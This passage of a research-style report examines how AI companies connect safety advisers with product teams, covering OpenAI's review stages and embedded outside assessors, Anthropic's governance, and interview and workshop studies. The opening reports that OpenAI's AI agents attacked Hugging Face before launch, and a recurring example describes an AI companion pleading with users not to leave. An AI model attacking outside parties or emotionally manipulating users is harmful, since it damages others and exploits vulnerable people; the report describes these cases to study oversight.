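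In late 2026, the latest published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seems to have been that of 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its practices to new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* and designated its model Astra as the first to reach the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity.

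The newest account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before people outside the company can use it. OpenAI tightened its process after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, which showed that a model can do damage before it is launched. The extra review gives advisers a chance to object some time before the release date.

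The November post is vaguer than the framework about the SAG. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. Perhaps the SAG will see only the difficult cases, which would be sensible if there are many reviews. But if staff decide each time whether to involve it, its influence will depend partly on people who want the model to move to the next stage. The SAG also needs specialists to produce the evidence it reviews. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. The company denies doing so.

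In November 2026 OpenAI also arranged for staff from four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to supplement its internal advisers by assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already presented outside assessment as extra evidence for safety claims and a protection against blind spots. According to the company's announcement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code and monitoring systems. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff approved by OpenAI get six weeks of access to a handful of models, without payment. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, may ask for redactions, and bars Transluce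 from publishing results about internal-only models, although the board committee will receive the full findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for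 such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, named after the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. At the time of the 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, it was unclear whether this officer owned the company's AI risks or only advised on them, though Anthropic may have clarified this since. If a dangerous model gets through, an officer who owns the risk is responsible for the mistake, but one who only advises can show that they warned against it.

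More information is available about how Anthropic is governed at the top, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. Stokel-Walker describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the appointment of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees.

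Anthropic's trustees could in principle replace directors, who could then replace executives, but this would be a very slow way to settle an argument about a launch. If a safety adviser and a product group disagreed two weeks before a release, the model would have been in use for months before the executives changed. The trust's powers therefore can't substitute for a rule on who decides releases. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to leave the decision to the board. Because a prospectus is written for investors, this omission doesn't prove that Anthropic lacks such a rule.

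For Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, only a general pattern is clear. Google and Anthropic both belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which describes how its members usually assess their most capable models. An internal team first measures what a model can do, then judges whether the protections are adequate, and the developer may bring in outsiders to supplement either step. Because this description covers several companies, it omits details specific to Google, such as which body would hear a disagreement between a safety specialist and a product manager, and whether that body could refuse a launch.

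### The designs side by side

In the table, "not established" means that these accounts leave the point open. The company may still have a clear internal rule or have published one elsewhere.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI (severe risks only) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts contact | The product group, under rules that require it to classify features and report sensitive uses | A rule: models need a safety review to advance | Not established | Not established |
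| Stage | Early advice on new capabilities, review before release, monitoring afterwards | Research, use by employees, public release | Not established | Capability tests, then a check of protections (the Forum's general pattern) |
| Authority of the advisers | Guidance and central review; who may refuse is not established | SAG recommends on safeguards and approves threat models | Responsible Scaling Officer: adviser or risk owner unclear in 2025 | Not established |
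| Reporting line | Council of vice presidents under the president and technology chief; contact with a board committee | SAG to company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Officer's reporting line not established | Not established |
| Escalation | Whistleblowing process covers AI concerns; route for a launch dispute not established | Chief executive or a designated alternative decides; board committee can halt a release | Trust can replace most directors; route for a launch dispute not established | Not established |
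| Published counts | Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and over 450 sensitive uses in a year; refusals not established | None found | None found | None found |

Microsoft explains in full how an ordinary feature reaches an expert, but says little about who has the final say if the expert objects. OpenAI is clear about who decides and who can overrule the decision, but only for dangers that most product groups will never create. A company could copy both arrangements and still have no rule for settling a disagreement between a safety adviser and a chatbot manager about 31 worrying conversations.

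The only counts in the table are Microsoft's, and counts of what the reviews led to would be more informative. Without naming any product, a company could publish how many reviews ended with no change, a new design, a delay or an abandoned feature. OpenAI's outside assessors may end up with a better record of this kind than most internal advisers. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It also has a written procedure for raising disagreements, first with a contact at OpenAI and then with executives and the board committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. A similar record and procedure would help safety advisers who work for the company.

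### The case for a central team

All these designs are based on the assumption that somebody at the centre should be responsible for safety advice. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group tested this by asking their panel of 12 experts whether they agreed that companies should centralise the management of responsible AI in one function. Only half agreed or strongly agreed. The organisers counted 11 in favour of a mixed design, based on their reading of the written comments. According to a note to the chart, 92% "mentioned" centralised management, which is weaker than supporting it.

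The simplest argument for a central team is that somebody has to be in charge. Linda Leopold, who led responsible AI at the clothing company H&M, wanted a dedicated team to provide expertise, leadership and coordination. David Hardoon, who ran a data company and held a senior AI post at a bank in the Philippines, added that a central function makes standards uniform and saves effort. If ten chatbot groups each defined emotional dependency for themselves, they would probably arrive at ten definitions, and more groups would then adopt the most convenient one.

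A central team may also notice problems that no single department covers. Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement. She thought engineering, security, product and legal staff needed to handle different parts of responsible AI, but that working completely independently was unhelpful, so someone needed to look at all the parts together. In the companion example, the lawyers might check the age limit and the designers the tone of voice, while neither group considers what happens when a thirteen-year-old lies about their age and then can't get the companion to end the conversation.

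Some supporters of centralisation wanted the central function to delegate much of the work. Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica strongly agreed with the statement, then described a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which a central function helps business units appoint champions, makes sure those champions receive training, and checks that the units follow the company's rules. Goldman did not strongly agree, but described a fairly similar company.

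Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a research scientist at Intel, described a slightly different model, in which a council with members from several functions reviews an AI project throughout its life and gives the developers training, feedback and support. A network of champions complements the council. Compared with Microsoft's separate office, such a council brings more kinds of knowledge to a review, though its members may have other jobs that compete for their time. Watkins stressed help and consistency but did not say whether the council could stop a project if its developers made no changes in response to feedback.

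Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising. She accepted that a central team can put every project through the same checks, but thought this became a disadvantage when a project was complex. She also argued that responsible development should involve everyone in the chain, with each unit taking the role that suits its expertise. Her argument is partly about knowledge. A central reviewer who sees a complicated product for one afternoon will miss a good deal, and what Huising's health physicists learned on their frequent visits gives this part of her argument some support.

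A weakness of Sonna's alternative is that the unit that understands a complex product best is often the one that built it, and the company judges that unit on the product's success. Microsoft's rewritten standard may partly answer her first objection, because not every project has to go through the same checks. It sets core requirements for every product and extra ones for particular situations, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversation. But the choice of checks still begins with the product group's own answers.

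The panel does not settle the matter, because its members gave principles, and none of the published answers describes a launch that a central team changed or a harm that a decentralised company missed. The article also advises companies that front-line managers know best which parts of the process are not working, a point that the formal designs tend to leave out. A product manager who thinks a review is pointless may be making excuses, but may also be the first to notice that the review serves no purpose.

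## Interviews and surveys of responsible-AI staff and product managers

A company's published procedures describe where disagreements about a launch are supposed to be escalated, but not how often a product manager replies that there is no time. Researchers have learned about such replies by asking the people involved, mostly the advisers. These answers are voluntary and hard to check, but they are the closest view outsiders have of how product groups refuse advice.

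### Side projects and bad press

When Rakova and colleagues held their interviews in late 2019, responsible AI was often a side project. Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on it alone, and eleven did so outside their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated a model that was about to be released, and the company created a full-time team only because of their results. One interviewee said that many volunteers could not figure out how to fit this work into their performance reviews.

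Rakova and colleagues sorted the answers by what was common, what was beginning to appear and what people hoped for.

| Question | Common in 2019 | Beginning to appear | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After pressure from the press or regulators | When its own reviews turn up a problem | Early, by anticipating risks |
| How does it measure success? | Revenue, clicks and similar figures | Company-wide measures of responsible-AI risk | Effects on society, as part of product teams' targets |
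| Who is accountable? | Often nobody, because roles are unclear | Several teams, with review boards and escalation to management | Everyone involved, through routine product processes |
| How does it settle conflicting goals? | Individuals follow their own values | Rigid incentives, which can discourage the work | Leaders turn the company's values into goals for each employee |

Most interviewees hoped that companies would one day require a responsible-AI review before releasing a new feature, and Microsoft now describes such a requirement. Rigid incentives were a setback. When a company specifies exactly what it rewards, employees may find it harder to justify other work than they did when the rules were vague.

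Six of the 26 interviewees worked in product management. All six had also taken on responsible-AI work, so their answers are weak evidence about managers who would rather avoid it. Twenty-one interviewees lived in the United States. Several described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, though Rakova and colleagues do not report why.

### Friendly colleagues with no time

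For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology and consulting companies with at least about 6,000 employees. The lead author contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results, because the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements, while contented employees may have seen no reason to talk.

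Most product teams were pleasant to deal with. One interviewee, a doctoral student who had held several responsible-AI jobs, said that everybody was happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation needed time, money or a change to the product, because the advisers had no authority to insist on it. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for each piece of work.

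Launch dates took precedence over the responsible-AI staff's advice. Executives set the dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers, who controlled everyone's time, resisted recommendations that would delay a release. An adviser called Sam (all names are pseudonyms) met no hostility, but colleagues said they had to get to launch. Appealing to a vice president did not necessarily help. A former adviser explained that vice presidents gain nothing by backing a team that gets in the way of a product.

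Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when any serious change had to be rushed. Gabriel, an adviser with a background in philosophy, thought earlier contact would remove most of the anger about late suggestions, and wondered why teams waited so long. Perhaps some teams prefer to wait, because an adviser can hardly propose a major change a week before launch.

The companies' measures of success caused another problem. Many companies have a "North Star" metric, the figure they most want their products to raise, such as monthly users. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems gave little support for collecting it, so the company went on favouring engagement.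 James was in much the same position as the *Columbia* engineers, who had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

Some engineers accepted the advice but reasonably asked for a numerical target, since without one they could not tell when the work was finished. When one adviser recommended tools that compare how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%. He often had no clear answer, and the law did not provide one either.

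In the companion example, pleading with the user to stay in 31 of 200 conversations is plainly too often, but an acceptable limit is harder to set. Even if the group repeated the test and found no pleading, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, since a companion with that rate would complete 200 conversations without pleading roughly one time in twenty. At a million conversations an evening, it would plead in 15,000 of them. A safety team that wants the group to act on its advice probably still has to choose a limit and defend it.

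The third barrier was frequent reorganisation. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects other people had already tried. Advisers lost contacts they had spent months building. Losing them would matter a great deal if influence depends on personal contact as much as it did in the Army clinics. A company that reorganises could at least try to keep the same adviser with a product group.

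### How advisers get a hearing

Advisers who cannot order a change have to find someone who wants it or give someone a reason to want it. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, used to ask around a product team to find out whose opinion the others followed, then made sure that person was there when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, limited how often she messaged engineers because she needed their help and could not risk annoying them.

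Good relationships also give advisers early news of what a team is building, as waste collection did for the health physicists at Eastern. The drawback is that advice goes to the teams that welcome it. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up entirely on teams that were indifferent or irritated, even though those teams probably needed the advice more.

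An ally in management can supply some of the authority an adviser lacks. A few employees in the 2019 interviews persuaded their leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, after which it was sometimes easier to get funding and set up formal reviews. These reviews can continue after the person who argued for them leaves, but until they are in place, the adviser relies on an ally who may change jobs in a reorganisation.

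Many advisers also change their vocabulary. Kate, the doctoral student, hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product. A manager who would resent moral criticism may be glad to fix a defect, since that is already part of the job. This works for a chatbot that forgets what a distressed user has just told it, but much less well for the companion's pleading, which the group might not consider a defect if it brings users back.

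Talking about quality also makes it hard to say that the company should not build something. Several of Kate's fellow interviewees described a case in which no improvement to the model would have been enough, and the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature. An adviser who has spent a year offering to make products better may struggle to raise this, and the product group may feel misled when the adviser does.

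Law is a stronger argument when it applies. Advisers often cite regulations, including ones not yet in force, and Deng and colleagues report that this works especially well in companies where legal and compliance departments already have executives' attention. Citing the law makes the adviser's request an obligation rather than a favour, and lets the product manager explain a delay to a superior without defending it as a personal choice. But an adviser who relies only on the law has no further argument if a lawyer replies that it doesn't forbid the behaviour in question, such as an AI companion sulking. A social scientist who had worked at two large companies told Ali and colleagues that advisers may be unable to make the case at all when the law is unclear.

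The financial argument has a similar weakness. According to Deng and colleagues, many advisers tell executives that responsible AI pays in the long run by keeping customers' trust and avoiding legal trouble, and some of the 2019 interviewees added that repairs cost less before launch than after it. This may well be true in general, but an adviser who argues from profit in a particular case has more or less agreed that profit should decide it. If the pleading raises subscriptions, the manager can use the adviser's own argument to reject the repair.

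Customer requests are more concrete than a promise of long-run profit. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining how models reach their results gained support once customers visibly wanted it. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can ask for such explanations. But lonely people who depend on an AI companion are unlikely to ask for a version that is easier to leave, so customer demand could weaken the safety team's case.

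Bad publicity gets attention faster than any of this. Some people in the 2019 interviews would ask in a meeting what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a feature. One collected screenshots of a system's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues. An executive can understand a screenshot without statistics and easily imagine it on a front page. But this directs effort towards harms that a screenshot can show, such as a racist answer. A user who gradually stops seeing friends may never have a conversation that looks shocking. Managers may also stop listening if the adviser predicts a scandal every month and none comes.

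Some advisers try to make their advice easier to follow by providing automated tests that product teams can run themselves. More teams then run the tests, but they may not understand them. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, and used the results to argue that their model was fair. In another, participants deleted the column recording people's sex, although other information in the data can still reveal it. A product group that has misused a test may be harder to advise than one that has run no test, because it believes it has already dealt with the problem.

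Rakova and colleagues borrow the term "tempered radicals" for employees who change a company through small, persistent steps instead of open confrontation. One interviewee kept telling colleagues that a prototype built for one region was not meant for wider use, and that a model others called complete still needed checking. This kind of resistance rarely causes conflict and may prevent harm, but it leaves no record and earns no credit, so the company may conclude that it does not need the person who did it.

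Product teams also resist quietly. Some acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it. Others tried to hand all the repair work to the advisers, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to do it.

None of these studies compared tactics, so the evidence for each is mostly that an adviser thought it worked. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. But almost anyone who has given advice for several years could say the same, and the figure does not measure what share of recommendations clients ignored.

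### The price of speaking up

Dave started the AI ethics work at his previous company and then left it. He realised that if a serious problem came up around a launch, he would be the one to see it and more or less have to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. In his view, companies leave it to advisers to tell a team to cancel a release, though the advisers are often too junior to make that decision. Sam also found it risky to call loudly for a product to slow down, because the company's process had no step for this and she had to appeal to its leaders.

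Ayesha, an interviewee and a Black woman, thought that many of the people most committed to responsible-AI work had experienced discrimination, and that this made it harder for them to stay silent. Some of the hostility she met at work reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums, but she felt she had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines, as a warning of what could happen to them. Fear alone could keep an adviser quiet, though twenty-five interviews are too few to measure how much greater the risk is for people from marginalised groups.

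Formal reviews can protect individual advisers from blame, which is a reason to have them regardless of whether they help advisers win arguments. An adviser who personally objects to a launch gets blamed for the delay. When a committee objects under a rule that applies to every product, the product group has less reason to blame one person. A small minority of the interviewees worked at companies with a similar process, in which product groups had to assess a product's likely impact early on and a committee reviewed and approved sensitive uses. These interviewees mostly approved of the process. They thought a checklist would not fix a product by itself but could bring it to the attention of an expert who would then ask better questions.

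In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief drawn from the same interviews, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) went further and argued that government regulation could protect these workers and help formalize their work. The interviewees agreed that regulation would make executives take the work seriously, especially if it came with fines. Some worried that rules suited to one company would harm another's users, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic information.

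### How product managers see it

Ali and colleagues also spoke to Siva, a director at a large technology company who had no responsible-AI role. He bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted the fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product and that each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racially biased algorithms, but he denied ever having noticed an ethical problem around a launch and said such issues rarely arose because the company was well managed.

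Siva's point about capacity is reasonable. A central team of thirty cannot inspect thousands of features, and a director who has already passed several launch reviews may sincerely wonder what another would add. But he could not know from inside his own process whether the existing reviews looked for bias at all.

Other managers may never have had the chance to resist advice from a responsible-AI team. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies and asked about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is small and drawn from acquaintances, but it suggests that some advice is ignored because it never reaches the person who could follow it. Where this is the problem, introducing the adviser to the product group would help more than giving the adviser a new veto.

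*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* is the fullest account from the product side. The version published in June 2026 combines 25 interviews with product managers in the United States and an international survey of 303 people in similar jobs. The managers thought of themselves as guardrails, people who uphold standards set by their superiors and do not make independent ethical decisions. Earlier research, including the interviews with ethics workers, had portrayed them as gatekeepers who decide whether a product ships and whether anyone deals with its ethical problems first.

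If the managers are right, safety advisers may spend much of their time persuading the wrong person. The adviser believes the product manager could approve five more weeks, the product manager believes only an executive could, and the executive may assume the two of them have settled it. Each can then feel that someone else is responsible, and the researchers found that this feeling was one of the things that held managers back.

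A less flattering reading is that managers with a good deal of power may prefer to describe their job in a way that places the blame higher up, and an interview with a university researcher is an obvious opportunity to do so. One way to test this is to look at what managers do when their superiors have expressed no view. The study provides partial evidence. Without encouragement from the organisation, managers reviewed their own or their team's work and set standards for protecting private data, but they needed support from above for audits, adversarial testing and delays to a release.

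The companion case fits this division fairly well. Its manager could accept the new goodbye message, but the five-week repair would mean missing a target that an executive had set. An adviser in this position might do better to take the message change to the manager and, with the manager's knowledge, take the longer repair to that executive.

Managers were up to fourteen times more likely to follow some practices where leaders showed commitment and the organisation had principles for responsible AI. The effects on other practices were smaller. The researchers used logistic regression, which usually compares odds, so the figure probably refers to odds rather than to the share of managers. For example, if 10% of managers without such support test their products for bias, their odds of doing so are 1 to 9. Fourteen times those odds is 14 to 9, or about 61% of managers, which is roughly six times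 the share.

The same person reported both the leaders' commitment and the team's practices, so an employee who likes the company may have overrated both. Companies with committed leaders may also have more money or stricter customers. Still, the managers and the ethics workers both thought that little would change without support from senior leaders. Because the two groups have different interests, they are less likely to be making the same excuse.

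The samples limit what an AI company can learn from these findings. A large technology company based in California sent the interview invitation to its employees and partners, with a promise that it would not see the answers. The survey respondents were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and each received four dollars. More than half lived in the United States and about a quarter in the United Kingdom. More importantly, anyone in product management who used generative AI at work could take part, even if they only asked a chatbot to summarise meetings. For that person, responsible use may mean keeping customers' names out of the chatbot rather than delaying the launch of an AI companion.

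Some managers may fail to follow advice because they do not know how. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn broad principles into instructions engineers could carry out. In workshops, people in product and research roles found they had underestimated what fairness testing would require. Advisers can mistake this difficulty for reluctance. A specialist who spent an afternoon with the engineers might solve the manager's problems, while pressure from an executive would only add to them.

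Managers can also reasonably question whether advisers represent the public's views. A 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance, but cared less than the public about transparency, accountability and privacy. Advisers should therefore ask some users before claiming that users would object to a feature.

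### More roles, the same priorities

Responsible AI work had become more formal by 2025. In the studies from 2019 to 2022 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work. Some discovered bias by accident or began an assessment after a casual conversation at work. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts, regular testing procedures, and steering committees with members from several departments. Companies now judge some employees partly on whether they document how models perform, which is close to what people hoped for in 2019.

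Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change may come from whom researchers recruited. Emmanuelle Vaast, however, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023. They thought their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. But they had also had three more years to learn what people in their position are expected to say, and they could recognize that ethics matters without spending more time on it.

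More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. This is a count of papers, and many of them may describe the same few large firms. The researchers also usually asked about obstacles, and often questioned people whose own work was at stake. People in other jobs, such as accountants and network engineers, might well complain of low priority too. Still, the finding is hard to dismiss because it stayed the same for six years while so much else in the field changed, and because people outside responsible-AI roles reported it as well.

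A company can create many new safety roles without changing its priorities. Suppose it employs two advisers and 200 product staff, and five years later has 20 advisers and 4,000 product staff. Each adviser now serves 200 people instead of 100, even though the safety team is ten times larger and its work has become a profession. If launch dates still determine what gets done, the new advisers may mostly produce more advice that busy product staff postpone. Deng and colleagues found that responsible-AI teams were often badly understaffed and that specialists burned out from doing work beyond their roles. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time for responsible-AI work than large companies did.

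Generative AI has made the advisers' job harder. Designers and policy staff in recent studies found the new models more opaque than older ones, which mostly sorted things into categories, and struggled to define a fair answer when a model can write almost anything. Researchers studying conversational products found that existing toolkits were poor at detecting emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone. The safety team in the companion example would therefore have to invent its test for pleading, and the product manager would have some reason to call the test weak.

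How far these findings apply outside the West is uncertain. Deng and colleagues give two irreconcilable figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and 38%, but on either count the United States is the largest source. The few studies from Asia suggest that some arguments would be less persuasive there. In several of them, technically trained staff were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI, often citing a company culture that put innovation first. In Europe, by contrast, practitioners often said they had learned about these issues through data-protection law, and in Germany they also pointed to the tradition of works councils, through which employees have a say in how a company runs. An adviser in Munich may therefore be able to rely on an existing habit of joint decisions, which an adviser in Shenzhen or San Francisco would have to build.

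The growth of formal roles also worries some of the people who hold them. Practitioners in several studies had too little time to do the work properly and feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Deng and colleagues compare this with what happened after the United States outlawed employment discrimination. Companies built up personnel departments and procedures, and courts came to accept the procedures as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed. To avoid repeating this, Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for less paperwork and instead make companies justify the trade-offs they accept and show what they did about each risk they found.

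## Trials of ways to engage product teams

Some researchers have tested ways to engage working engineers and product teams, including invented stories, workshops, a card game and earlier meetings, because interviews can't show whether people would have behaved differently if their company had approached them another way. The researchers mostly recorded what people did during the session. That shows whether a method gets people to take part, which is useful to know because many don't, but it doesn't show whether a product became safer.

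### Templates that few people used

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nadia Nahar and six colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first watched a technology company try the usual approach. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours sitting in on three meetings of its governance team, which promoted responsible AI across the company; eight meetings of project teams; and four one-to-one sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. The company did not allow recording, so they relied on notes, along with seven interviews and informal conversations.

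The governance team coached people, broke its requirements into steps, wrote training material, checked on progress and brought in outside help. But the data scientists did the minimum when their managers asked. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her current task. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately told the researchers that the project had none.

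Being helpful was evidently not enough for this governance team. It helped people with extra work that it had itself created, whereas the health physicists at Eastern took chores off the scientists' hands.

Nahar and colleagues set out to improve the templates but concluded that better ones would not help people who saw no reason to open them. They suspect that years of news about racist and sexist algorithms had led the data scientists to equate fairness with race and gender, so a project that involved neither looked safe. It may also be that client deadlines came first and nobody was penalized for skipping a section. Notes from meetings at one company aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

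### Stories about the reader's own product

The researchers then tried to change the belief that a project carries no risk. In one of their invented stories, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The software puts off maintenance on one lift because it gets hardly any use, although a disabled employee depends on it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

They call such examples sticky stories, after *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some ideas. A sticky story should be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the reader's own project, and a set of them should cover different people and harms. A language model, GPT-4o, writes them roughly like this:

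1. The user describes the product, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The model lists people whom the product could affect, including some the user may have overlooked. For a film recommender, these include producers whose income depends on what it recommends.
3. It writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm, then writes new versions using the first drafts as examples of what to avoid.
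4. The software groups similar stories and picks from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones are.
5. The model adds detail and raises the stakes, a second model checks the result, and the software keeps the two most severe stories.

A generic warning to the companion group would be that lonely users may become dependent. A memorable story might be about a widower who stops answering his daughter's evening call because the companion sounds hurt whenever he leaves.

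For the test, Nahar and colleagues wanted people who did not already care about responsible AI, so they advertised the study as being about evaluating machine-learning models in general. They got usable results from 29 practitioners. Each worked on their own project and completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment, one about access to resources and opportunities and the other about stereotyping and demeaning output. Everyone did one part without stories. For the other part, some got two sticky stories and the rest got two ordinary stories of about the same length, which the same model had written from a single simple prompt.

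| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in the first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

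Readers of sticky stories spent about three times as long on the second task as on the first. Reading time alone can't explain this, because the ordinary stories were equally long. Readers of sticky stories also added about four and a half times as many new categories of harm as the other group. That ratio overstates the effect, because they had found fewer categories at first and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, the sticky group averaged about 2.2 categories and the other group about 1.5. The difference remained clear after the researchers adjusted for the first task and for participants' experience and earlier interest.

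The groups also reacted differently while reading. Several people in the ordinary group skimmed, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a story as the answer. In the sticky group, a participant who worked on code-writing models had called responsible AI irrelevant to the field and listed no harms in the first task. They found the stories implausible but then conceded that such a model could work worse for code written by people who don't use English.

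Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants and got nine replies. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, stricter labelling and new terms and conditions. Of the three from the ordinary group, one had changed nothing and two were vague or still planning. People with something to report are more likely to answer, and nobody checked the replies. Nahar and colleagues did not measure effects on products. They note that time spent can reflect confusion, and that thinking aloud in front of a researcher may make participants look more engaged than usual.

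The software selects stories for severity and surprise without estimating how likely they are, a weakness that the test could not reveal. When the researchers had a language model assess 120 sticky and 120 ordinary stories, it rated 89% of the sticky ones relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. The researchers admit that some of the sticky stories were overly dramatic. If a safety team sent product groups the two most alarming stories for every feature, the groups might soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

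Sticky stories would probably help most in a group that says it has no concerns. The manager of the companion chatbot already knows about the pleading, and hearing another story will not get him the five weeks he needs.

### Letting the team work out its own duties

In Google's moral imagination workshops, facilitators ask engineers to work out for themselves what they are responsible for, which has something in common with Schein's process consultation. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) says the workshops mostly serve teams at an early stage and have four parts.

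The team first says which values it thinks its work serves. The facilitators then present a scenario about the team's technology five or ten years from now, which ends on a cliffhanger. Participants take roles and argue against each other. Next they learn some moral theories, to help them look at a problem from several angles, and apply them to a trade-off in their own work. Finally they write "responsibility objectives", which can go into the product's specification document or the goals Google uses to track the team.

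The companion group might imagine a town where most teenagers have had the same AI friend since primary school. One engineer would speak for a parent and another for a school counsellor. If the workshop went well, the team itself would propose that users can leave without an argument, and write this next to its target for daily use.

Between 2019 and 2025, Google staff ran more than 70 of these workshops for about 1,000 people, each usually lasting a day or two. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 ways a workshop can fail, based on the workshop records and interviews with facilitators and some participants. Some participants suspected a trap and asked whether the facilitators would block them for what they said. Others had just been through compulsory ethics training or a review whose recommendations they could not apply,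 and expected more of the same. Teams close to a launch tended to postpone their workshops. In one workshop, a facilitator got the team's system architecture wrong and several engineers visibly lost interest, until a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and showed that the ethical point still held.

The lasting effect of a workshop seems to have depended on what the team wrote down. Objectives that teams added to their goals or product requirements still came up in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation typically had little lasting effect. This difference may be due as much to the teams as to the method, because a team that rewrites its goals probably cared more from the start. Written goals can also go out of date. One team shelved its objectives after a reorganisation changed its project, but an internal website and a presentation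 it had made for colleagues kept the discussion going.

None of this establishes that the workshops change products. In 2023, Lange and colleagues wrote that they were making a conceptual case and would study effectiveness separately. Three years later, they still had no formal evaluation of outcomes and no systematic data on whether teams carried out their objectives. Every team had volunteered, so the records don't include the most reluctant teams.

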